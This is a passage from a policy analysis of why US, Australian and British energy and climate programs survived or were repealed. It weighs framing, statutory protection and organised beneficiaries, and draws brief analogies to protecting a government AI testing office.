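Several researchers have asked whether places that gained investment became more Democratic in the 2024 election. Most used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups of places changed. Suppose the Democratic share of the vote fell from 45 to 42 per cent in counties that gained a factory, and from 47 to 44 per cent in similar counties that did not. The share fell by 3 points in both groups, so the factories had no apparent effect. The method works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the factories.

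*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson 2026) compared votes for president, Congress and governor in counties that received investment with votes in counties that did not. It weighted the counties without investment so that, on average, they resembled the counties that received it. *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, made a similar comparison for clean-energy factories, and *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* made one for announced investments in low-carbon manufacturing.

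*Unrequited Love* uses another method, regression discontinuity. An area qualified as an energy community if enough of its jobs were in fossil fuels and its unemployment rate was at least the national average. Areas just above and just below these cut-offs should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in how they voted probably comes from the extra credit. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, did a simpler analysis. It looked for an association between a county's vote and its number of federally supported projects, including those from Biden's infrastructure and semiconductor laws.

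| Study | Estimated effect on the Democratic vote in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | No consistent gain or loss |
| Bergquist and Shepherd | Indistinguishable from zero |
| *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* | +0.15 points (plausible range −0.10 to +0.41) |
| *Unrequited Love* | −0.39 points (plausible range −0.78 to −0.02) |
| Center for American Progress | +0.028 points for each project |

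On the last estimate, a county would need about 36 projects for its vote to shift by one point. The effect may be larger in some places than the average. In *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, Pike (2025) also found no general effect, but reported a shift of 2 to 3 points towards the Democrats in communities under pressure from both lost industry and the move away from fossil fuels. That shift could be due to chance, but Pike predicted the pattern from a theory and found supporting evidence in local voting data from Michigan.

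These results are discouraging for Democrats who hoped that factories would win elections, but they only partly test whether jobs and investment could protect the law. A Republican voter in Georgia could want to keep the local battery plant, tell their representative so, and still vote for Trump because of inflation or immigration. The law's survival depended on Republican representatives fearing the loss of the credits, which could happen without their districts electing Democrats.

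### Whom people thanked for the factories

Gazmararian and colleagues looked at an earlier step, whether people knew that the federal government had anything to do with the projects near them. They surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and measured how far each person lived from new solar farms, wind farms and clean-energy factories. People in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than those farthest away in the same state, but they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible. The surveys could have missed a small effect on whether people held him responsible, but they rule out one much larger than about 7 points.

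Nationally, 49 per cent of people said their governor was responsible for clean-energy investment in their state and 41 per cent said Biden was, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, an article on the research from Harvard. The question asked about "your state", which may have favoured governors. Public statements about 327 manufacturing projects, gathered by Gazmararian and colleagues, suggest another reason governors came out ahead. Governors commented on about two-thirds of the projects and the Biden administration on about half, mostly soon after the law passed. Companies thanked governors and local officials more often than Biden.

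The companies had good reason to thank a range of politicians, since they would have to deal with whoever won the next election, and states had often given them land, roads and tax breaks. Gazmararian described asking a local politician in Weirton, West Virginia, an old steel town, who was responsible for the battery factory being built there. The man laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which the governor took to ribbon-cuttings.

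Bergquist and Shepherd heard much the same when they interviewed local leaders and workers near two battery plants that Ford was backing. The plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, was expected to create 1,700 jobs, or one for every 78 residents. The plant in Hardin County, Kentucky, was expected to create 5,000, or one for every 22. Almost everyone they spoke to valued the jobs, but most thought that state money had secured the plants and that Ford had already spent too much to pull back. When asked about losing federal incentives, local leaders said the money for their own project was already in place. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

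Union leaders in the building trades were the exception. They understood what the federal credits did for their members, who attended public meetings to support the Michigan plant. But few union members lived in that rural area, and most of the plant's future workers had not yet been hired or moved there, while opponents already lived nearby. In August 2024, three candidates in Marshall Township, Michigan, campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant, and all three won. Hardin County saw no similar backlash, possibly because the state had bought the site two decades earlier, which left local officials with few decisions for opponents to attack.

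Bergquist and Shepherd found only one tweet by a senator or representative that linked either plant to federal support, and it came from a Democratic senator from Michigan. Republican legislators from both areas criticised electric vehicles and the federal policies behind them. Biden's team may have kept quiet on purpose, because putting his name on a factory in a Republican state could have turned people there against it. Gazmararian thought that sharing credit could make a policy last longer by making it less partisan, but that local groups would then have to explain where the money came from.

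Advocates of the reliability framing face the same trade-off. If an AI testing office avoids the word "safety" so that neither party objects, the people who benefit from its work may not know which office to defend. A hospital whose AI system makes fewer mistakes will probably credit the company that sold it. That company would know what the government's tests had contributed, so it is much more likely than its customers to defend the office.

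### Where support for renewable energy did rise

The best evidence that the law changed minds comes from *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026), which compares counties that had depended on fossil fuels and had high enough unemployment to qualify for the energy-community bonus with similarly dependent counties that did not qualify. By 2024 the qualifying counties had 33 per cent more renewable generating capacity than expected from the comparison group, or 11 per cent more after excluding projects that companies had planned before the law passed.

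Balkir then used a national survey of about 60,000 adults a year, which includes a question on whether states should have to generate a minimum amount of renewable electricity even if prices rise a little. After the law passed, support for this rose by 5 percentage points more in the qualifying areas than in the others. Among Republicans who did not call themselves strong supporters of their party, it rose by 10.5 points from a base of about 50 per cent. Among parents, it rose by about 8 points, whichever party they favoured.

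Among Republicans, support for renewable energy rose most in families earning between $20,000 and $60,000, and construction wages in the qualifying areas rose by about 7 per cent relative to wages elsewhere. Both findings fit the idea that people came to support renewable energy because they gained from it. Balkir suggested that parents may have liked the tax revenue for schools, but had only anecdotes to support this. People in the qualifying areas did not become more supportive of limits on carbon emissions or stricter rules on clean air and water, so any effect of jobs and wages on their views did not extend beyond renewable energy to the rest of climate policy.

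*Unrequited Love* examines the same bonus and finds a slight fall in the Democratic vote. The two results are compatible, since a person can come to like wind farms without changing how they vote. In a district with 100,000 voters, a 5-point rise creates 5,000 new supporters of renewable energy, but few voters choose a party on energy policy alone. If, for illustration, one in twenty of these supporters switched parties over it, 250 votes would move, or a quarter of a percentage point, which a representative who usually wins by 20 points could ignore.

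Public support can also fail to influence Congress because people do not know what their representative is voting on. The survey asked about state requirements for renewable electricity and mentioned neither the federal credits nor the bill that cut them. Someone could support the state requirements and never hear about the bill. The Republicans whose views changed most were also the least attached to their party, and such people are probably less likely to vote in the primaries that decide who holds a safe seat. Representatives also had to accept or reject the cuts to the credits as part of a single bill that contained Trump's tax cuts, border policy and changes to Medicaid.

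### When local interests did win votes

CSIS's analysis describes a 2023 vote in which some legislators did put local clean-energy companies ahead of their party. Biden had blocked new tariffs on imported solar panels that might have come from Chinese firms, and Congress voted on overruling him. Companies that made panels in America wanted the tariffs, while companies that installed imported panels did not. The House voted for the tariffs by 221 to 201, with 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans breaking with their parties.

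For each solar factory in their district, Democrats were more than twice as likely to break ranks and support the tariffs. The number of installers in a district had no detectable effect on the vote, although the Republicans who defected also said they were protecting local solar businesses. This is a correlation from a single vote with few defectors. Still, the defectors' public statements match the statistics, and the result shows that clean-energy factories can influence Congress.

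Defecting on the tariff vote was much easier than defecting in 2025. The vote concerned one issue, and a defector did not have to hold up the president's whole program. The solar industry was divided, so a member could side with a local company without seeming to be for or against clean energy in general. Democrats who defected could also present their vote as a defence of American factories against China.

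### Which explanations fit the evidence

Weak attribution, voters' failure to connect the projects with the law, explains why so few of them pressured Congress. It cannot explain why the members who wrote the letters voted for the repeal, because they knew what their districts stood to lose, but it may have made that choice safer for them. Gazmararian argued that when a company asks a Republican for help, the member is less willing to defy party leaders if voters at home will not understand what they lost because of the vote.

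Dan Gearino argued in Inside Climate News' *What Does the 'Big Beautiful' Debate Tell Us About the Politics of the IRA?* that the climate law had too little time to build support. When Congress debated the repeal, a battery plant that Honda and LG were building in Ohio had hired about 450 of an eventual 2,200 workers, so most of the people who might have called their representatives did not yet work there. Obama's health law had been in force for seven years when it survived a repeal attempt in 2017, while the climate law had been in force for less than three. But the health law also gave people protections they could recognise as their own, such as the right to insurance despite an existing illness, so we can't tell from this comparison whether time or design made the difference.

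Other evidence suggests that a short delay would not have saved the climate law. Gazmararian and colleagues found that people living near factories already in operation were no more likely to credit Biden. Bergquist and Shepherd note that both states they studied had been trying to attract carmakers for decades and that Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law passed. Passing the law a year earlier would therefore have done little to speed up either project. Researchers cannot yet tell what effect ten years of steady employment would have had.

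In Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test*, a former adviser to the previous Republican Speaker said that the party also had to find savings to pay for Trump's policies, and that the climate law was "absolutely in the crosshairs". Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under Biden, argued that the law had become a large target only because it worked so well. New factories gave the law more possible defenders but also increased the savings from repeal.

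Congress looked at the credits because it needed savings, but that need does not fully explain its choices. The same bill enlarged some other energy credits at a cost of about $40 billion and still increased the deficit overall. Trump had campaigned against what he called the "Green New Scam". He attacked wind and solar power most often, and they lost their credits much sooner than other sources of clean electricity.

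Party discipline best fits the votes. Members who had praised the credits voted to cut them when one or two refusals could have stopped the bill in the House, and several former Biden aides and Republican strategists attributed this to loyalty to Trump. Ramamurti, who had helped run Biden's industrial policy, told Olorunnipa that he had underestimated how far legislators would put "the ideological line" ahead of their own constituents and local businesses. The evidence cannot fully separate loyalty to Trump from sincere support for the rest of the bill, because members voted on the credits and the rest of the bill together. The solar tariffs suggest that more Republicans might have defended the credits in a separate vote.

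The climate law had factories and workers on its side, and supporters in the governing party described it as a matter of competitiveness. It still lost about half its value once the president made it a test of loyalty. An AI testing office lacks those factories and workers, although it costs so little that Congress would not close it to pay for tax cuts.

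## Which energy programs survived a change of government, and why

Several other energy and climate policies, including an American label for efficient appliances, a program of disaster grants and an Australian public bank, fared better than the 2022 law and outlasted governments that wanted to end them. Supporters of these three talked mainly about something other than climate risk, but so did supporters of several policies that did not survive. Britain's main climate law has stated the risk openly since 2008 and is still in force. Statutes and votes explain these outcomes better than how the policies were described.

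### Why some reforms last

In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to American reforms after they pass, focusing on laws meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised groups. He argued that passing such a law settles less than its supporters expect, because the groups that lost can try again once the public stops paying attention. A reform tends to last if it removes the institutions that opponents could use to reverse it, and if people make investments that pay off only while it stays in force.

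Airline deregulation is a well-known example of a reform that lasted. In 1978 Congress began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares, and it later closed the agency that had controlled both. Airlines bought planes and built up hub airports to suit the new rules. An airline that wanted its old protection back had no agency to ask, and its rivals would have fought the change.

In the tax reform of 1986, by contrast, Congress closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but many of the breaks returned over the following years. Its tax committees had kept the power to grant new ones, and no industry had built its business around the old ones staying closed.

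On this account, the reason politicians first gave for a program matters less than who would have to vote to end it and who would lose money if it ended. Framing could still help if it brings in groups that later defend the program.

### Nuclear power and batteries kept credits that wind and solar lost

The 2022 law offered the same tax credits to every kind of power plant with no greenhouse gas emissions. The 2025 repeal set different deadlines for different technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026). Wind and solar projects qualify only if they began construction before 5 July 2026 or start producing electricity before 2028. Nuclear, geothermal and storage projects receive the full credit if they begin construction by the end of 2033, and part of it if they begin in 2034 or 2035.

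Electric vehicle credits fared worst. Those for new, used and commercial vehicles ended on 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the credit for chargers ended the following June.

The split between power sources is a useful comparison because Congress decided it in a single vote and the credits had the same legal basis. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy thought the purpose of the credits mattered. It wrote that the cuts fell on provisions "primarily aimed at addressing climate risks", including those for wind and solar. Nuclear power, by contrast, has long had supporters who care little about the climate.

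But supporters of wind power had also been making an economic case for decades. In *OBBB Leaves Iowa Alone*, Wang (2025) describes how Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, promoted wind from 1993 as a way to bring rural areas growth and cheaper energy. Iowa now gets nearly 65 per cent of its electricity from wind. When the credits came under threat, Iowa's Republicans defended them by pointing to jobs, manufacturing and energy security. Wind still lost its credit, while batteries, which developers often install beside solar farms, kept theirs.

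A difference between the technologies fits the result better. Many Republicans objected that wind and solar farms stop producing when the weather changes. Reactors and geothermal plants do not have this problem, and batteries help with it. A new argument about jobs would not answer that objection.

Money also affected which tax credits survived. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) gives official estimates of what Congress saved between 2026 and 2033. Restricting the credit for building clean power plants saved $136.7 billion. Ending the separate credit for existing nuclear reactors would have saved about $25 billion, and Congress left it in place. Keeping the credit for new reactors would also cost little, because companies are unlikely to finish many before the mid-2030s.

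Congress largely spared investments that companies had already made. Wind and solar projects that began construction before 2025 can still claim the older credits, which the repeal left almost unchanged. Patashnik's theory predicts this kind of protection, but the protection did little for future projects.

Even the credits that survived became harder to use. *Now We Decide the Future of U.S. Climate Policy* (Arun, 2025) warns that nuclear and geothermal developers might fail new tests of their links to Chinese suppliers and investors. The government office that lends to unproven energy projects lost staff and most of its uncommitted money. Congress also extended the clean electricity credit to fuel cells regardless of their emissions.

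### A consumer label and a research agency

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary label for appliances and buildings that use less energy than usual. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced it in 1992 under George H.W. Bush. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the program claims to have saved Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs. Shoppers who buy a labelled fridge get a lower energy bill, even if they never think about the climate.

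Trump's first administration proposed ending federal money for ENERGY STAR, and in 2025 his second administration planned to eliminate it. But Congress had ordered the EPA and the Energy Department in the 2000s to run such a program, as Fortune noted. The Alliance to Save Energy's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* reports that Congress provided $33 million for 2026 and specified that the EPA should use it to run the program. Trump signed the budget law in January 2026.

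Manufacturers and suppliers had a direct interest in the label because it helped them sell efficient products. The trade association ASA lobbied both Congress and the administration to protect the funding. The benefit claimed for the program was real, and companies that profited from it worked to defend the program.

ENERGY STAR kept its name and budget, but in March 2026 the EPA agreed to hand leadership of the program to the Energy Department. ASA expects the transfer to finish by July 2027. Some supporters took this well. One said in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) that the department had already shown it could run a partnership with business. But staff cuts had slowed the certification of new products, according to *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (Contracting Business, 2026).

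The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy research too risky for most private investors. Congress created it in 2007 in a law about American competitiveness. Trump's budgets for 2018 to 2021 all proposed closing it, but Congress raised its funding from $306 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021. Its defenders included universities, start-up companies and Lamar Alexander, the Republican senator who led the committee that wrote its budget.

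In 2017 the Energy Department held back $91 million of the agency's money because it expected Congress to agree to close the agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that this broke the law, and the department released the money. For 2026, Trump asked for a deep cut instead of closure, and Congress again kept the agency open.

ARPA-E is the closest precedent for the competitiveness argument, since its supporters have described it from the start as a way to keep the country ahead in technology. But it was also established by statute and backed by universities that benefited from it and by a powerful Republican, so we can't tell from its record what the argument would have achieved alone.

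Both programs' funding was also harder to cut than the tax credits. Annual spending bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by filibuster, a rule that allows unlimited debate. Republicans would have needed Democratic votes to remove the programs' funding in those bills, but they could cut the tax credits on their own through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority, and they did. Democrats had used the same procedure to pass the climate law in 2022, so the next majority could use it to undo the law without their votes.

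Needing new money every year is also a weakness. *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026) reported in July that full-year spending bills for 2027 were stuck. At the president's request, Congress can also vote by simple majority to cancel money it has already approved, as it did with public broadcasting funds in July 2025.

### Disaster grants and military planning

Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) pays for work that reduces damage from future disasters, such as flood defences. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created it during Trump's first term, using money Congress had set aside for prevention. Its name refers to resilience, not climate. On 4 April 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending the program. The agency's acting head called it "wasteful and ineffective", according to FedAgent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program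 after Federal Court Order*.

Twenty states sued in July. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a senior FEMA official then told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In December, Judge Richard Stearns ruled that FEMA had ended it unlawfully. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) lists his reasons, which included a budget law passed by Congress and the constitutional rule that Congress controls spending. None of them depended on whether BRIC was a climate program or a resilience program.

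The ruling did not require FEMA to award any particular grant or stop it from replacing BRIC with a different program later, according to an update to the Congressional Research Service (2025) briefing. FEMA was slow to comply, so 22 states and the District of Columbia went back to court. Smart Cities Dive reported that in March 2026 the judge accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze had contributed to the delay, but ordered the agency to invite new applications. FEMA reopened the program that month with $1 billion.

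FEMA did not mention the court ruling when it announced that the BRIC grants would return. *FEMA to Relaunch Climate Resiliency Grants, Complying With Court Order* (Dance, 2026) reports that the agency blamed Biden for making BRIC too "focused on 'climate change'" and promised to manage it better. The program's neutral name had not kept it from gaining a partisan reputation. But the name may still have helped FEMA restart the grants while claiming to rescue them from Biden's priorities.

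FEMA awarded no BRIC grants for almost a year, from April 2025 to March 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' account of an October 2026 GAO report. Before the program shut down, about 700 applications worth $2.2 billion had been waiting in the final stage of review. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities struggling to scale back projects they had planned for years.

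Protection took longer for another group of grants. In August 2026, a federal appeals court restored an order that stops the EPA from cancelling $20 billion in clean-energy grants (Merino, 2026, *Federal court says EPA cannot terminate $20 billion in clean energy grants*). A lower court had first issued the order 16 months earlier. A recipient without other money could have closed in the meantime.

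The Pentagon's climate work had a weaker legal basis, since much of the planning rested on presidential orders and internal directives. For years, officers and officials had defended the work as a matter of readiness, because flooding can stop a base from launching aircraft. It had Republican support in 2017, when 46 House Republicans helped defeat an attempt to remove a required report on climate threats to military bases.

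In March 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that his department did not do "climate change crap", and he ordered officials to stop climate planning and remove references to climate from mission statements. His order still allowed officials to assess the weather's effects on operations and make bases more resilient. Congress had written base resilience into law in 2018, defining it in terms of extreme weather and changes in environmental conditions.

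Here the wording probably did make a difference. Staff could keep raising a sea wall if they described it as storm protection. Planning for how a warmer world might change the military's missions was harder to describe without the word "climate", and nobody outside the department had much to lose if it stopped. An AI safety office could likewise keep its tests of whether products work but lose its studies of dangers that have not yet appeared.

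### Australia repealed a carbon price and kept a public bank

In July 2012, Australia's Labor government began charging the largest polluters A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emitted. It returned much of the money to households through lower income taxes and higher pensions. Separately, it created a public bank, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), and gave it A$10 billion over five years to lend to clean-energy projects, expecting the loans to be repaid.

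Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, campaigned against the carbon price as a tax on electricity and promised to abolish both it and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC). He won the September 2013 election, but Labor and the Greens could still outvote his government in the Senate and at first blocked both repeals. New senators took their seats in July 2014, including three from a party led by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman whose nickel refinery had to pay the carbon price. Palmer's senators voted to repeal the price, and the Senate passed the repeal by 39 votes to 32. But Palmer had promised to keep the CEFC, so the government could not get the votes to close it.

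Both policies were set in statute, and the same Senate decided whether each survived. The obvious difference was who paid and who benefited. People could see the carbon price in their electricity bills, or at least hear Abbott blame the price for those bills. They did not need to defend it to keep their compensation, because Abbott had promised to keep most of the tax cuts and pension increases after repeal. The bank added no charge to anyone's bill, and the developers and commercial lenders who worked with it had reason to want it to stay open.

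The two programs were also framed differently, but accurately. The carbon price was openly a charge on emissions, and the bank was an investor. Calling the carbon price an investment program would not have taken the charge off electricity bills.

In 2015 Abbott's government told the bank to stop investing in wind farms and small solar systems. Abbott lost the leadership of his party that September, and his successor relaxed the restrictions and later dropped the plan to abolish the bank. After Labor returned to office in 2022, it added about A$20 billion to the bank's funds. The CEFC kept its name, money and legal powers throughout, but for a time its work depended on a government that wanted to abolish it.

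### A climate law that names the danger

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and states this purpose plainly. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) traces it to a bill drafted by two Friends of the Earth campaigners in 2005. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, adopted the cause to improve his party's image, and the Labour government gave in partly because it did not want to be the only major party against a law. In October 2008, 465 members of Parliament voted for the Act, including 131 Conservatives, and five Conservatives voted against it.

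Under the Act, the government must set a limit on emissions, known as a carbon budget, for each five-year period, twelve years in advance. It must also prepare policies that can meet the limit. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to the committee but can reject its advice, and the Act does not specify which policies to use.

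Courts have enforced these duties. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the Conservative government's plan was unlawful because it gave too little detail on how the country would meet its target. The government published a new plan, and in May 2024 the court ruled against that one too. The rulings made ministers write better plans, but a government can still choose weak policies or fail to carry out good ones.

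The Act stayed in force under five Conservative prime ministers. One of them, Theresa May, strengthened its 2050 target in 2019 from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country still emits. This is a better record than most programs with economic justifications have. But although the Act has survived several changes of government, no government so far has been determined to repeal it.

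The Act may not survive the next change of government. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, which May called a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that was leading the polls at the time, had promised to abandon net zero.

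In June 2026 the House of Commons voted 329 to 93 to approve the carbon budget for 2038 to 2042, which requires emissions to fall by about 87 per cent from 1990 levels. All 85 Conservatives who voted were against it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). On 27 November, Badenoch said that nobody could stand as a Conservative candidate without signing a commitment to repeal (Self, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*, 2026).

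The next election is due by August 2029. A government with a majority in the Commons could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, and the House of Lords could usually only delay it. The Act has no equivalent of the 60-vote rule that helped American programs, so its main protection was an agreement between the parties, which has ended, although the law has hardly changed.

In the June debate, a minister recommended the new carbon budget partly on grounds of growth and national security, according to the record in Westminster Brief. Opponents also used economic arguments. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that the Lords voted by 61 to 60 to regret that the carbon budget would bring higher energy prices, lost industry and lower growth. The vote had no legal effect, but it illustrates a risk of defending a program on competitiveness grounds, since opponents may make their own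 competitiveness argument and voters may prefer it.

The Climate Change Committee estimates that reaching net zero will cost about £116 billion over 25 years, or roughly £70 per person per year. An energy researcher quoted by Carbon Brief says high gas prices were the main cause of recent high bills. But households can't easily tell how much of their bill comes from climate policy, and Reform UK's *Our Pledges To You* promises to save each household £90 a year by removing carbon costs.

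### The cases side by side

The table compares the policies by what supporters told the public, what the law required, who benefited, how visible the cost was, and what had happened to each by late 2026.

| Policy | Main justification | Legal basis | Organised beneficiaries | Visibility of costs | Name, money, powers and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credits for nuclear, geothermal and storage | Energy supply, jobs, climate | Tax law | Utilities, developers, battery makers | Low | Name and money kept into the 2030s; stricter rules on foreign links; work continues |
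| US credits for wind and solar | Jobs, cheap power, climate | Tax law | Developers, factories, landowners | High in budget estimates | Money ending for new projects; earlier projects keep it |
| US credits for electric cars | Jobs, cheaper cars, climate | Tax law | Carmakers and buyers | High, up to $7,500 a car | Ended in September 2025 |
| ENERGY STAR | Lower energy bills | Statute and annual budget | Manufacturers, suppliers, builders | Low, $33 million a year | Name and money kept; leadership moving; certification slower |
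| ARPA-E | Innovation, competitiveness | Statute and annual budget | Universities, start-ups | Low | Name and powers kept; still funded; research continues |
| BRIC | Disaster resilience | Statute and reserved funds | States and towns | Low | Name and powers restored by a court; no awards for 11 months |
| Pentagon climate work | Military readiness | Mostly executive orders | Few outside the military | Low | Climate name and planning dropped; work on bases allowed |
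| Australia's carbon price | Lower emissions | Statute | Few who would lose from repeal | High, in electricity bills | All ended in 2014 |
| Australia's CEFC | Clean-energy investment | Statute and guaranteed funds | Borrowers and lenders | Low | All kept; work narrowed in 2015 and later expanded |
| UK Climate Change Act | Climate risk | Statute and court-enforced duties | Clean-energy firms, campaigners | Low at first, now disputed | Name and powers kept; target raised; opposition pledges repeal |

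### What framing adds to the explanation

Supporters openly justified two of these ten policies as ways to reduce emissions, and one of the two is still in force. Supporters of the other eight relied largely on different reasons, and five of those policies have survived at least in name. That is a slightly better survival rate, but the rates would be equal if one of the five had ended. The comparison therefore gives almost no support to the idea that an economic or security argument is enough to make a policy last.

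Legal protection fits the outcomes more closely. The tax credits and the carbon price ended because legislatures voted to end them. The Pentagon's planning ended because much of it could be cancelled without a vote. ENERGY STAR and the CEFC survived because their opponents lacked the votes to end them. BRIC came back because a judge required FEMA to follow laws that Congress had passed.

Saying that a program survived because nobody had enough votes to repeal it doesn't explain why the votes were missing. Low cost was probably part of the reason, since Congress saves little by abolishing a $33 million labeling program. Having beneficiaries also helped, but wind power had them and still lost its tax credit when a determined president wanted it gone and Congress could repeal it by a simple majority.

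Framing may have helped attract some of these beneficiaries. Appliance makers joined ENERGY STAR because the label would help them sell appliances, and ARPA-E's promise of innovation appealed to Republican senators. In both cases, the promised benefit was also real.

The Pentagon and BRIC cases suggest that wording can also give a government hostile to a program a respectable way to keep part of it. This is useful, but the officials who accept the new description also decide which part to keep. They may keep protection against ordinary storms and drop the study of larger risks.

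The clearest practical lesson for AI safety is that a testing office would be better protected if a statute named its tasks and Congress had to vote to remove its funding. Such an office would be less exposed than the Pentagon's climate planners were and closer to the position of ENERGY STAR. It would still need staff, and BRIC's lost year shows that a court can restore a program faster than an agency can restore its work.

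### Why a few cases cannot settle the cause

Well-known survivors are a misleading sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments defended 100 programs by their economic benefits and later closed 80 of them. Someone who studied only the 20 survivors would find an economic argument behind each one and might conclude that such arguments make programs last, even though most programs defended that way had closed. This is selection bias, in which the choice of cases distorts the answer.

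Including failed programs reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, because the failures people remember are large and bitterly contested, like Australia's carbon price. The sample would still miss small research offices that closed without press coverage, or that survived because ministers didn't know about them. A small AI testing office may have more in common with those obscure programs than with a national carbon price.

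Advocates' choice of arguments also depends on the program's circumstances. They are more likely to talk about consumer savings when a program saves consumers money, and those savings may protect the program whatever advocates say. Advocates may also turn to economic arguments because a program is already in trouble, which would make the arguments look less effective than they are.

Ten cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Even if justification, legal basis, beneficiaries, cost and the strength of the opposition each took only two values, there would be 32 combinations, most of them without a case. The cases also depend on one another, because Congress decided the fate of all three groups of tax credits in one bill. Several outcomes could still change, including the transfer of ENERGY STAR and what happens to the British Act after the next election.

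A fairer test would choose programs before anyone knew which would survive. Trump's first budget proposals listed dozens of programs that he wanted Congress to eliminate. Researchers could record how supporters had justified each one, its legal basis, its cost and its beneficiaries, then check what remained several years later. The list would include obscure programs as well as famous ones, but it would still omit programs whose supporters had described them so well that no president considered closing them.

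## Energy programs that lasted while their climate purpose weakened

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which makes American fuel companies blend biofuel into gasoline and diesel, has lasted under two Republican and two Democratic presidents. Congress justified it partly as a climate measure, but it has grown even as the government dismantles climate policy. In March 2026 the EPA set the standard's highest biofuel volumes ever, six weeks after withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gas emissions from cars (EPA's *Final Rule* (2026)).

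A tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide also did well in the 2025 budget law that cut the credits for wind and solar power. Both programs kept their names, money and powers, but it is much less certain how far they still reduce the risk of climate change.

### How a purpose drifts

Goal drift can happen in four steps:

1. Supporters join several purposes together to pass or protect a program.
2. One group that gains from the program organises.
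3. That group gets the rules revised in its favour.
4. Officials begin to measure success by what the group receives.

Suppose a town pays landowners to plant trees along a river to reduce flooding, and wins farmers' support by letting them sell the fruit. The farmers form an association, which persuades the council to pay for trees on higher ground, where fruit grows better. A few years later, the council's annual report lists the tonnes of fruit harvested but not the height of the river. The program is popular and well funded, but the town floods as often as before, even though everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

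### The Renewable Fuel Standard

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. Biofuel was supposed to replace imported oil, support farm incomes and reduce emissions. The 2007 law required corn ethanol from new factories to produce at least 20 per cent lower greenhouse gas emissions than gasoline, from growing the corn to burning the fuel. But it exempted any factory whose construction had begun by 19 December 2007, the day George W. Bush signed the law.

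Most of the climate benefit was supposed to come from "advanced" fuels, which must cut emissions by at least half and cannot be made from corn starch. The law set a target of 36 billion gallons of biofuel by 2022, according to The Counter, a food news site. Corn ethanol could fill 15 billion gallons, leaving 21 billion for advanced fuels. In 2022, the requirement still left room for the full 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol, but the EPA required only 5.63 billion gallons of advanced fuel, about 27 per cent of the original goal.

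Production problems are enough to explain this shortfall, without any lobbying. Congress had counted on fuel from grasses, wood and crop waste, but companies never managed to make it cheaply in bulk, and the law requires the EPA to lower the target for these fuels when production falls short. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule that sets volumes for 2026 and 2027, also cut the 2025 target for these fuels from 1.38 billion credits to 1.21 billion, with each credit representing roughly one gallon of ethanol. Most of the fuel that now counts towards this target is gas from rotting waste, which only specially built vehicles can burn.

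By late 2025 American plants could make more than 18 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, and corn growers, ethanol producers and farm-state politicians of both parties all had reason to defend the standard. Refiners opposed it, and their trade group, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (2026), challenged the latest volumes in court in May 2026. Small refineries had won many exemptions in 2025, but the EPA added 70 per cent of the fuel exempted for 2023 to 2025 to the requirements for 2026 and 2027, so biofuel producers kept most of that demand.

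The 2026 rule helps American farmers in ways that have little to do with emissions. It keeps 15 billion gallons for conventional fuel, nearly all of it corn ethanol, although the EPA expects supply to fall short and other biofuels to fill the gap. It removes renewable electricity from the program. The agency also plans to give fuel made abroad or from foreign ingredients half the credit of American fuel, starting in about 2028. Diesel from imported used cooking oil would then earn half as much as diesel from American soybeans, although California and other states that pay according to emissions generally reward diesel from used cooking oil more.

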